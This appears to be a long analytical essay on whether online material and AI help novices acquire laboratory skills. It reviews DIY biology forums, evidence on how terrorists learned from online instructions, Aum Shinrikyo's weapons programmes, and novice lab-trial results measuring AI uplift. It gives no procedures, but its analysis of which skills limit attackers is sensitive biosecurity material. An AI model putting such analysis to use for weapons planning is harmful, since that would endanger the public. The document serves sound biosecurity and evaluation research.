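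Germany had the liveliest online groups of the three countries. Its DIY biologists ran forums and messaging groups on subjects such as mushroom growing and sustainable agriculture, and many people belonged to several. They also used these groups to arrange meetings and workshops. Some travelled as far as South America to work on a project in person, and others went to international camps to learn new techniques. The forums therefore helped people find teachers and collaborators. That lowers the barrier for beginners who know nobody in the field, but they still need someone to teach them.

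Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers on the Facebook, Slack and Meetup pages of community laboratories. Long-standing members used the term "zombie spaces" for groups that look active but don't respond. Most of the posts asked about meetings, introductions to the laboratory or support for a project. They show that many people who wanted to learn didn't get as far as asking a technical question, but they are not a fair test of how well forums solve technical problems.

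DIYbio.org also ran a free web page called Ask a Biosafety Expert for several years from 2013. Anyone could send in a question and a professional would answer it, but the service dealt with safety, not with why an experiment had failed.

### Does belonging to the community close the gap?

The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from beginners, and one reasonable objection is that it is a poor guide to how skilled they could become. Community laboratories offer practical workshops and bring novices together with trained scientists. Free university courses cover the theory, and open collections of protocols give step-by-step instructions for standard exercises. On this view, a motivated person could become competent over a few years without enrolling anywhere, and a survey taken in their first six months would not capture that progress.

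A member of brmlab, a hackerspace in Prague, says the founders of its biology laboratory went from DIY biology to careers in science or business, and that others there were following them. *Envisioning grassroots science* reports that several Canadians joined a community laboratory after finishing a science degree because they wanted laboratory experience. One found it an effective way to learn in their own time and at their own pace. These Canadians already knew the theory but still lacked practice at the bench, and they went to a laboratory to get it.

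The surveys may even undercount self-taught members who became skilled, because neither shows whether respondents took up DIY biology before or after working in academia. A self-taught member who gets a university job will appear in the next survey as someone who has worked in academia, and a researcher will count them as evidence that the movement consists of trained scientists.

However, the people who run the laboratories are well placed to know whether membership regularly turns novices into skilled experimenters, and they mostly report that more people want to learn than they can teach. A German organiser was more optimistic and thought volunteer mentors were teaching well, but that would still be a success for mentoring. The Prague founders and the Canadian graduates all had a laboratory and other people around them, and none of these cases shows someone becoming skilled from online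 courses and forums alone.

An individual can therefore close the gap, but this doesn't show that the internet had closed it. Learning in a community laboratory is slow, and only a few people can do it at a time. It is also a poor choice for anyone with something to hide. At Genspace, for example, the directors assess each new member and project for safety, and most directors of American community laboratories had contacts in the FBI by 2013. A person could still learn ordinary techniques there and misuse them somewhere else, as Grushkin and colleagues accept.

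The route also depends on having a laboratory nearby. Grushkin and colleagues counted at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America in 2013, and DIYbio.org's directory listed 64 worldwide in 2026, but such directories are not very reliable. In *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (August 2026), the organisation says it has just corrected several outdated entries and merged some duplicates. Some laboratories have certainly closed. British members thought interest had peaked in about 2016 or 2017, and by 2022 only the laboratories in Cambridge and London were registered for genetic modification. The Manchester group had moved on to other things, and Montréal's laboratory closed its space that year. Organisers blamed rent, lack of funding, overworked volunteers and the pandemic. Chappell et al. (2025) also say a shortage of money has limited the impact of American community laboratories.

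The movement's online side seems to have faded more than its laboratories. The DIYbio mailing list grew from 3,300 members in 2013 to more than 5,100, but in May 2026 one member called it "mostly dead" and said the movement's chat server was more active, "but not very". He asked what had killed DIY biology, and Randall (2026) replied that at least part of it simply "went local". Randall had co-founded a community laboratory in Durham, North Carolina, in 2016. By 2026 it had eight or nine active members, had helped launch one agricultural biotech company and was hosting another. Its members communicated mostly with each other, and Randall suspected that some had never heard of the mailing list.

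## Did violent groups learn practical skills from online instructions?

People planning violence usually can't take a class or ask questions under their own names, as DIY biologists can, so they have a stronger reason than most to learn alone online. Levenson's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, a short history of terrorist training, reports that extremists were sharing technical instructions on bulletin boards and websites by the late 1990s. Hardly any of their readers attempted biology, and almost all the evidence concerns explosives and simpler weapons, but this is still the closest real-world test of whether online instructions spread dangerous skills.

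### Kenney's argument

In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Michael Kenney argued that the internet mostly couldn't replace training camps for terrorists, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the 2000s. He used the Greek word techne for technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that an expert can break down into small logical steps and write down. Militants can learn it from an instructor or a manual, but they need practice to gain what he called mētis, a practical cunning that varies from place to place. Kenney concluded that the internet spread a good deal of techne but was "not particularly useful" for spreading mētis.

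He had spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. In his longer account, the US Department of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), he reported that militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants. Secrecy hindered even this training, because many groups kept their members apart and novices had little contact with anyone experienced. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the same problem in covert state weapons programmes.

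Kenney summarised his main cases in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. In 2005, a less educated group had bombed London's transport system and killed 56 people, including themselves. Two of its members had trained in Pakistan. The group that bombed Madrid commuter trains in 2004 included drug traffickers, whose criminal contacts gave them access to explosives. Two of the September 11 hijackers, both veteran fighters, were originally supposed to be pilots but struggled even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

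These cases show that education and combat experience are poor substitutes for mētis, but the term covers at least two kinds of know-how. One is knowing how to do things like rent a flat without attracting attention, which is close to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. The other is the skill of hand and eye needed to build a working device. Only the comparison between the two British plots mainly concerns technical skill, and it involves just two groups. The Madrid bombers partly avoided the need for such skill by finding a supplier, much as biologists do when they order DNA instead of making it themselves.

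Kenney also explained that plotters can't easily practise because practice attracts attention, but without it they make mistakes that observant police officers can spot. Some groups let trainees practise only on the last day of a course, which was safer but taught them less. Someone learning at home with a resuscitation manikin can practise without attracting attention, so results from video training in ordinary skills probably overstate what a secretive group could learn that way.

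Kenney's inference from what militants did has a weakness. Many of the people he studied had access to camps and experienced comrades, so they may have learned in person because they could, rather than because online learning had failed them. A better test would look at people who could learn only online.

### How many offenders learned online?

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) used court documents, news reports and other public records to study 223 people who were convicted of terrorism by British courts or died committing it in Britain. The cases ran from 1990 to 2014. Of the 223, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and among cases since 2012 the figure was 76%. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack, and a tenth had used them to overcome a particular obstacle.

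"Learning" here means that someone looked for information, whether or not they could then use it, so this does not refute Kenney. Gill and colleagues count the 2007 plot in London and Glasgow as an example of overcoming an obstacle online because the plotters had researched techniques on the internet. Kenney counts it as a failure of skill. Both are right, because the plotters looked up techniques online but did not gain the skill to carry them out.

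The figures for online learning are also uncertain. The researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence of a behaviour, and could rarely confirm that it hadn't happened, so the true share could be higher than 54%. Some of the rise after 2012 may reflect police and journalists taking more interest in the internet.

Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017), in *Same Kind of Different*, questioned whether a crude search that confuses the searcher should count as learning, and pointed out that too much information can be as unhelpful as none. One offender in the British sample had 17,779 files of ideological material, more than anyone could have absorbed. Taylor and colleagues also suggested that some plotters may have gone online only to check what somebody had told them in person.

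American figures have a similar problem. Researchers writing in HSToday studied 231 Islamic State terrorists in the United States and found that more than nine in ten had used the internet in some way. Most had prepared for their "event" online, but this could mean booking a ticket for a journey to Syria.

Differences between groups are more informative than the totals. Gill and colleagues found more online learning among people who planned to use explosives, people who chose government targets, far-right offenders and people who acted alone. They think people turned to the internet when a task was difficult and they had nobody to ask. (Their abstract says cell members learned online more, but their results and discussion say lone actors did.) Taylor and colleagues offer another explanation for the finding about lone actors. If one member of a cell downloads something and shows it to the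 rest, only that person leaves a trace, even though all of them used it.

These differences are smaller than they sound. Gill and colleagues write that people who planned to attack government targets were 4.5 times more likely to learn online, but that figure is an odds ratio. Of those people, 83% had learned online, so their odds were 83 to 17, or about 4.9. Dividing by 4.5 gives odds of about 1.1 for the comparison group, or a share of about 52%. Plotters with government targets were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as the comparison group to have learned online.

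Among people who plotted an attack, those who had attended a training camp were significantly more likely to have learned online. If online instructions had replaced personal training, camp attendees should have needed them less. People who learned online were also more likely to have met other extremists face to face. Levenson describes a similar pattern, in which successful attackers often combined several ways of learning, and compares it to a collage. The simplest explanation is that committed people use whatever help they can find. These findings support Kenney's view that online material rarely replaced other training, but the material may still have been useful.

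People who carried out a lethal attack were also more likely than the rest of the sample to have learned online. This is weak evidence that the learning helped, because half of the offenders had not planned an attack. They had raised money or spread propaganda, for example, so they had much less reason to look for technical knowledge.

Kenney's conclusion seems right about manuals but too broad for the internet as a whole, because the internet also connects people. In one of Gill and colleagues' cases, plotters discussed a technical problem in detail online. Levenson calls the more organised version "cyber coaching", in which an experienced person gives a distant attacker detailed feedback and encouragement. This is closer to the telephone calls between Collins's laser builders than to a manual. Like someone answering on a forum, a coach can supply missing details but can't watch the learner's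 hands without a camera.

### Were attackers with personal training more successful?

*Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) studied 439 people involved in 245 jihadist attacks and plots in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2020. Of those who became extremists mainly through people they knew offline, 29% completed an attack, compared with 12% of those who did so mainly online. The offline group killed 370 people and the online group killed seven.

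The study sorted attackers by where they adopted their beliefs, not by where they learned their skills, so this result doesn't prove that online training is inferior, though people sometimes read it that way. Someone whose brother recruited him may have learned all his technical skills from a website. The study's figures on foreign fighters, who had joined a group or trained abroad, are more relevant. Of these 66 people, 29% completed an attack, compared with 28% of everyone else in the study.

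The length of training did seem to matter. Hamid and Ariza report an 80% completion rate for those who trained for more than a year, but they also say that the authorities caught 56% of these people. Both can be true only if the 80% is the number who completed an attack divided by the number who were stopped. Converting all their figures on that assumption gives lower rates:

| Time spent in training abroad | Completed ÷ stopped | Share who completed an attack |
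|---|---|---|
| Less than a month | 25% | 20% |
| Less than six months | 32% | 24% |
| More than six months | 63% | 39% |
| More than a year | 80% | 44% |

On these figures, people with short training did no better than people with none, and only long training was associated with more success. But fewer than 30 people had trained for over a year. The study also counts individuals, so a single large cell could account for much of the difference. Hamid and Ariza suggest that the longer courses taught people to evade the police, which is a different skill from building something.

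In the United States, including a returned foreign fighter made a terrorist plot less likely to succeed. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* (2016) found this when it examined the American cases separately, perhaps because the police were already watching known fighters. *Sometimes they come back* reached the same result with data up to 2017. Across the Jihadi Plots in the West dataset, which covers 1990 to 2010, plots that included a returned fighter were more likely to go ahead and to kill someone. The terrorism research centre START adds that attackers without foreign training have been far deadlier than any returned fighter in recent years. Weapons that need little skill are easy to get in the United States, so training may matter less there.

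British prison records give more detail about how plots fail. In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) examined professional assessments of convicted extremists in England and Wales, 137 of whom had taken the role of attacker. They too grouped people by where they had become extremists.

| | Mainly online | Both | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who got beyond planning | 29% | 39% | 66% |
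| Attackers who completed the plot | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| Share of failures due to police or security services | 100% | 84% | 87% |

The gap between 18% and 58% is large, but the online group had only about 17 attackers, so 18% is about three people. The types of attack also differed. Unarmed assault and vandalism made up more than a quarter of the offline group's plots. Almost anyone can complete those attacks, so they raise the group's success rate without showing that its members were more skilled.

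The last row, technical failure, is the most relevant to skill. It accounted for 9% of the failed plots in the offline group, 4% in the mixed group and none in the online group. In the great majority of cases, the police intervened before the plotters' competence was tested. Hamid and Ariza describe several plotters who exposed themselves by looking for an accomplice on social media and finding an informant or undercover officer instead.

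Completion rates mostly measure who avoids arrest. In Hamid and Ariza's data, people who had become extremists offline completed 60% of their attacks when they acted alone but only 19% when in groups. If skill were the main obstacle, groups should have done better, because they have more skill to draw on. But they also have more members who can give the plot away.

### Who is missing from the records?

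Researchers can only study plots that came to someone's attention. Gill and colleagues' sample leaves out plots that authorities disrupted without a conviction, and Hamid and Ariza acknowledge that many thwarted plots never become public. Someone who tries to follow instructions at home, fails and gives up will probably appear in neither study.

Records that omit people who gave up unnoticed could hide a large difference between learning from a manual and learning from a person. Suppose 100 people try to learn from manuals alone. Seventy give up unnoticed, the police arrest 20, and 10 carry out an attack. Another 100 learn from an experienced teacher. Twenty give up unnoticed, the police arrest 50, and 30 carry out an attack. The records would contain 30 people from the first group and 80 from the second, with success rates of 33% and 38%. The two methods would look almost equally effective,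 even though the group with a teacher produced three times as many attackers.

Other gaps could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. People who are good at concealing their activity may leave no evidence of what they read, so online learning will look less common among the most capable. And if the police monitor websites more closely than private homes, they will catch online learners earlier, regardless of their skill.

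Attackers who doubt their technical ability can also choose a method that needs none, and many have. The number of failed complex attacks therefore understates how much the need for skill deters people, because it leaves out everyone who never tried. A better test would compare people who attempted the same difficult task, some with a teacher and some with only online material, and judge them by whether they succeeded at the task, not whether police stopped them first. No such study seems to exist.

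### What carries over to biology?

Some of these findings should apply to any difficult technique. Having instructions is weak evidence that someone can carry them out, committed people combine documents with other help, and secrecy makes it harder to practise and ask questions. These findings come from different methods and match the experience of the laser builders, who had no reason to hide.

Knowledge of local life was decisive in several of Kenney's cases, but it matters much less in laboratory work. His dilemma about practice may also be weaker in biology, because many basic laboratory techniques are ordinary and lawful. But biological experiments often fail for reasons that are hard to identify, so a beginner working alone may learn less from practice.

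The British and American datasets contain almost no cases involving biology, so they can't show which of these matters more. Gill and colleagues do mention a man who in 2010 became the first Briton convicted of producing a chemical weapon. He had spent time on extremist websites, but they cite his case to show how his views developed and do not report how he learned to make the weapon.

The best-known attempt by a violent group to develop both chemical and biological weapons came before most people had the web. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious cult, set up programmes for both in the early 1990s. Its two main chemical attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured many more, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former senior members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and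 concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones to a group that wanted to kill large numbers of people.

Analysts often explain the difference by saying that biological work needs more tacit knowledge than chemical work. The cult had money, several years, scientific literature and university-trained staff for both programmes, so a shortage of instructions is unlikely to fully explain the biological failure. A chemist who repeats a procedure with the same ingredients and conditions can expect much the same result, whereas a biologist has to keep something alive and must often judge from experience whether it is doing well. If this explanation is correct, anyone judging by successes with online instructions for explosives or chemicals would overestimate how much similar instructions could help a novice in biology.

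One cult with two programmes is a very small sample, though, and the programmes differed in more than subject. The head of the chemical programme had suitable training, while the head of the biological programme had studied viruses even though the cult worked largely with bacteria and their products. In an attempted attack in 1993, the cult released a harmless strain that could not have caused the disease, however skilfully staff handled it. Better written information might have prevented that mistake, so it is poor evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. The chemical programme also had accidents and failed attacks, so its work was not as simple as following written instructions.

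Aum's record is evidence that scientific training and documents don't guarantee success in biology, even for a well-funded group. It is much weaker evidence about how much more tacit knowledge biology needs than chemistry, and we can't infer from it whether forums, videos or a remote coach would have changed the result.

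## What can novices do in a laboratory with only the internet?

The most direct evidence comes from a trial designed mainly to test AI. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The results from the internet-only group are the closest so far to a fair test of how far online material can take a beginner with a lab bench but no expert to ask.

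### How the trial worked

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) Each person worked alone on five tasks:

- **Micropipetting:** measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
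- **Cell culture:** keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- **Molecular cloning:** joining pieces of DNA into a small ring.
- **Virus production:** getting cells to make a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.
- **RNA quantification:** measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

The core series of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so participants could succeed at that task without having built any DNA themselves.

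Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve in each task but not how. Participants had to find a method online, work out which machines they needed, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The only teaching they received was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, which everyone took before random assignment.

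The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia, suppliers' websites, scientific papers, textbooks and free courses. They could read forums and question-and-answer sites but not post on them. The team blocked email, messaging and every AI model it knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Four of the 76 later said they had used AI during the study, two of them only once, and leaving those four out changed no conclusion.

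The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, who interviewed the poliovirus team, and the virologist Jens Kuhn, both of whom had already taken part in the debate over tacit knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided some of the funding and had a representative on the board, but it had no authority over the study's design.

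### What the 76 achieved

Five of the 76 people, or 6.6%, completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rate for each task. The middle column below shows what the team assumed about the internet-only group when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Planning assumption | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
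| Micropipetting | – | 78% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | – | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% |

These rates count everyone who dropped out as a failure. Of the 64 people in the group who kept attending, 7.8% completed the core sequence and 62.5% succeeded at cell culture. The group with AI did no better on the core sequence, at 5.2%.

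Cell culture is the most striking result. Biologists usually learn it from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet 42 of the 76 beginners managed it alone, far more than we would expect if online material could not help people acquire somatic skill. They were slow, though. It took about 45 days for half the group to succeed, and people typically needed four attempts.

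Micropipetting took less time. Half the group had met the standard by about the third day, although the typical person needed eight attempts. Staff measured the samples that participants submitted, which revealed failures that someone practising at home might have missed.

Molecular cloning went much worse. Only 24% of the group produced even one acceptable ring of DNA, and the task required two without errors. Hong and colleagues point out that several tasks had barriers at the start, because participants had to research an approach and identify the materials before they could do any useful work. This was especially true of cloning, where they had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments.

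More than half the group learned a task reputed to need a mentor, while more than four-fifths failed at one that depended heavily on reading and planning. Collins's ranking would predict roughly the reverse, since missing written information should be the easiest thing for the internet to supply. The results show that hands-on tasks aren't always hard for beginners, but they don't prove that planning was a bigger obstacle than manual skill, because the tasks differed in length and in how strictly the team judged them.

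The lowest success rates also partly reflect the trial's rules. Participants couldn't attempt RNA quantification until the 23rd session, which left them 17 sessions for it. Only the 42 people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and nine of them succeeded, so a fairer rate for that task is about 21%. That rate also depends on the pass mark, which the team lowered to a fifth of its original level because it had supplied only small amounts of DNA. The team made this change after the trial but before learning which group each person belonged to.

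Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% of participants, or about one of the 76, would complete all three. Five did, because success was concentrated in the same few people. At least five of the nine who produced virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with at most nine of the other 67, even though no rule linked those two tasks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that treating each stage as independent will underestimate how many novices finish a project. A few unusually capable beginners will account for most of the completed projects, and the average participant's performance is a poor guide to theirs.

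### Who expected what?

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence. The median was 8% among 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, 30% among 17 virologists, and between the two among 30 biosecurity experts.

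Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The overall forecast of 12% may therefore have been about right, and the superforecasters' 8% was very close. The planning assumption of 18.8% and the virologists' 30% were too high.

Surprisingly, the virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have overlooked how much they knew, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Russian scientist had at the start of his interview. Or they may have been thinking of their own students, who can ask a supervisor for help. With only 17 virologists, though, the difference between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

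The trial's paper is inconsistent about cell culture. Hong and colleagues write that success was "much higher at baseline than anticipated" and that this challenges the view that the task would be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet their planning simulation had assumed a 53% success rate, almost exactly what they found. They may have meant that the result would surprise other specialists. The simulation was badly wrong about cloning and virus production, for which it assumed success rates more than three times as high as the actual ones.

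Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that people had disagreed sharply about what novices could do, and that the trial helped to establish a baseline. The virologists' median estimate had been more than four times the trial's result.

### What does it mean that people liked YouTube?

In the exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with access to AI ranked it above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey things like sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than a text conversation.

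That is plausible, and it agrees with what JoVE's editors say about film. But the ratings show only which resource people felt had helped them, and Kardas and O'Brien found that watching videos can make people overestimate their skill. These participants had eight weeks of practice to correct any such illusion, so their opinion deserves more weight than that of someone who has only watched. They still could not know how they would have done without the videos.

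The comparison between YouTube and AI is also less clear than it sounds. Participants with AI could choose among models from three companies, which split the votes for AI, while nearly everyone looking for a video goes to YouTube. These participants used AI more than they used any single website. The internet-only group had no AI, so its ratings put YouTube ahead only of sources such as search engines and textbooks.

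Hong and colleagues checked whether people who searched YouTube more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the internet-only group, each standard deviation of extra searching was associated with 1.6 times the odds of success, but the uncertainty range of 0.99 to 2.67 just includes no relationship. In the group with AI, there was hardly any relationship. Even a firm link would be hard to interpret, because persistent people both search more and try more, and people who get further into a task have more to look up.

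The ratings are therefore good evidence that beginners want demonstrations and will look for them, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 42 successes at cell culture depended on demonstrations.

### The trial measured a level, not a gain

Nobody in the trial worked without the internet, so the results show what 76 people achieved with online material but not how much the material helped them.

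The 55% success rate in cell culture does not measure how much the internet helped, because no comparison group worked in the same laboratory with only printed textbooks and the machines' manuals. If 50% of such a group had succeeded, the internet would have added about five percentage points. If only 10% had, it would have added about 45. The internet's contribution to the core sequence is also unknown, though it could not have exceeded 6.6 points and might have been close to zero.

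The past is a poor substitute for the missing comparison group. No one ran these tasks with untrained people in 1990, so we don't know that they would have failed, and the laboratory has changed since then. Active Site's participants had DNA fragments that someone else had made and commercial kits for some of the steps, so part of their success comes from de-skilling and would have remained without the internet.

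A better trial would add a group with printed material only, and perhaps another with text websites but no video. Cell culture would be the best task for it. If the true success rates were 55% with the internet and 35% without, a trial would need a little over 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So few people complete the core sequence that a trial would need about 300 per group to distinguish a completion rate of 6.6% from one of 2%.

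The missing group matters less for judging what AI adds today, since the trial directly measured what people could do without AI. But the trial can't show that tutorials eroded a barrier, because it gives no information about how high the barrier was before them.

### What the organisers supplied and what they took away

The success rates apply to the trial's conditions, some of which made the work easier than it would be for a person acting alone.

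The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Hong and colleagues say that their results can't show whether participants could have set up a laboratory themselves or carried out a whole project. The team also divided the work into separate tasks and set a clear standard for each, which is a large part of the planning in any real project. Participants who sent DNA away for checking had the result within 24 hours. Somebody working at home would have to know that the check was necessary and then find a company willing to do it.

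Participants also shared a workspace with others from their own group. They were supposed to work independently, but they could have learned a good deal by glancing at a neighbour's bench, much as Collins's laser builders learned from visiting a working laboratory. There is no way to tell how much they learned this way.

Other conditions made the work harder. Participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, so they had to fit all their reading into their 156 hours in the laboratory. That is about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined person could spend years. Since half the group needed 45 days to succeed at cell culture, some of those who failed probably ran out of time.

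The ban on posting and email meant that participants couldn't ask people online for help. They could find an answer on a forum only if someone else had already had the same problem. Hong and colleagues had a sound reason for the ban, since help from an expert on a messaging app would have ruined the comparison with AI. But the 6.6% therefore reflects only what novices could do with material already online. The rate would probably have been higher if they had been allowed to ask questions, though DIY biologists' unanswered posts suggest that many of those questions would have received no reply.

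It is unclear whether these conditions raised or lowered the success rate overall. The trial probably underestimates what the internet makes possible for someone who already has access to a laboratory, such as a student, because that person could read at home and ask for advice. It probably overestimates what the internet makes possible for someone starting from nothing in a spare room.

### How novice were the novices?

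Hong and colleagues studied laboratory beginners. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and the median person in the internet-only group scored 3 on a 30-point scale of previous laboratory experience.

The participants weren't a cross-section of the public, however. Across both groups, 81% were undergraduates, half were in biological subjects and about a third were in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Many would already have known what a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) is. The internet-only participants who took a non-verbal reasoning test scored 115.5 on average, higher than about 85% of people (the population average is 100).

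Reasoning ability seems to matter. Within the internet-only group, each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability was associated with nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while the small differences in laboratory experience had no clear effect. The estimate is less reliable because the team gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, so people who had left early did not take it. Still, average members of the public would probably have done worse.

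The participants also earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. The pay kept most of them coming, with the average participant attending 37 of the 39 sessions. But someone who wanted the result for its own sake might have tried harder or given up less easily.

The 6.6% therefore describes only bright students with little bench experience, working in a good laboratory with four weeks' worth of hours and a read-only internet. A graduate student in biology has a much higher baseline, which the trial did not estimate.

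### Another group at the bench

The only other internet-only group with published bench results had five people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and gave five of them only the internet. Participants had to put a supplied ring of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days, and each person had two attempts.

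One of the five finished on the first attempt and two more on the second. But when the researchers tested the three samples, only two contained proinsulin. The third person had passed every intermediate check, so a novice working alone, without the specialised instrument the researchers used, would have believed the experiment had worked. The same thing happened to someone in the group with AI.

The Los Alamos result of three out of five is not directly comparable with Active Site's 18% for cloning, because the Los Alamos volunteers received a finished DNA ring, while Active Site's had to build theirs. The Los Alamos volunteers also had more help. An expert gave them brief guidance whenever they were stuck, so they were not strictly an internet-only group. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task had been too easy to reveal a difference between people with AI and people without,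 and warned against taking the success rate at face value because of the help they had given.

Because the study had only five participants and allowed expert hints, it provides almost no evidence of how often novices succeed, but it is useful for showing where they got stuck. Four of the five passed the first day, but only one of those four passed the second day at the first attempt. This offers some support for the idea that beginners can often manage the opening steps of a routine procedure and then fail at a later one.

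### Groups on paper and on computers

In other studies, the internet-only groups did no laboratory work. These studies measure what people can find out and write down, which is a different ability from carrying out experiments.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems done on a computer ("in silico"). Participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between answering written questions with and without AI, and 47 people who could program worked on longer problems either with or without AI. Novices with only the internet were about a quarter as accurate as those with AI.

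This seems at odds with the Active Site trial, in which the internet-only group did about as well as the comparison group. A search engine should help more with written questions than with lab work. But the written questions were extremely hard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that on one of the eight sets, a test of virology troubleshooting, virologists scored only 22% on questions in their own specialities. A beginner who can't answer such questions may still be able to learn a routine technique that thousands of people have demonstrated on video.

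The participants also may not have done their best with the internet. Most of those answering the written questions were paid by the hour and had no incentive to do well. But a few people found some of the test questions posted in full online, which could have raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers and relied on their word.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone. This comparison doesn't show how many people succeeded with the internet alone. If 5% did, about 20% would have succeeded with AI, and if 50% did, about 82% would have.

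The staff at Stepnogorsk already had a feasible protocol and still could not produce the weapon. AISI checked some protocols in a real laboratory, but that shows only that a competent person could follow them, not that the novices who wrote them could.

The institute has also studied novices doing laboratory work and concluded that they can succeed at hard tasks when they have access to AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without AI, so this finding is hard to interpret until the institute publishes the corresponding figure for novices with only the internet. The institute says it hopes to release more of these results.

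Chan and colleagues summarise two earlier studies done on paper, an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people and an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams wrote attack plans. Both found little difference between internet-only groups and groups with AI. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, and recommend that future studies measure finding information, planning, carrying out the work and recovering from failure separately. A single score for "biological skill" would, for example, have hidden the difference in Active Site's internet-only results between 55% at cell culture and 18% at cloning.

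Laboratory trials remain rare because they are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR describes as comparable to the cost of some written tests, but it took four people more than a year. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reviewed what was known about novices and laboratory work, and they still relied on Active Site's trial of 153 people in Cambridge.

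## How should the pre-AI baseline be used to judge what AI adds?

To judge what AI adds, we need the same person's probability of succeeding at the same task under three conditions: with printed text alone, with the internet as it was before AI models, and with that internet plus AI. The difference between the first two probabilities is the erosion caused by online material, and the difference between the last two is AI's marginal contribution. People often measure one difference and draw conclusions about the other.

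No one can learn a task for the first time under three conditions, so we can't observe all three probabilities for one person. Researchers instead assign similar people to groups at random and compare the groups' success rates. Active Site's trial did this for the internet and AI, but it had no text-only group.

### What the trial found about AI

The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for all 76 people who had only the internet and all 77 who also had AI. The last column shows what the ratio would have been if everyone with AI had succeeded.

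| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 5.4 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 | 8.4 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 | 15.2 |
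| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 15.2 |

The best estimate is that AI raised the success rate in cell culture by 13.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 28.1. Among people who attended nearly every session, 62.5% succeeded without AI and 79.7% with it. That difference was statistically significant, though the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the added risk of false positives. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

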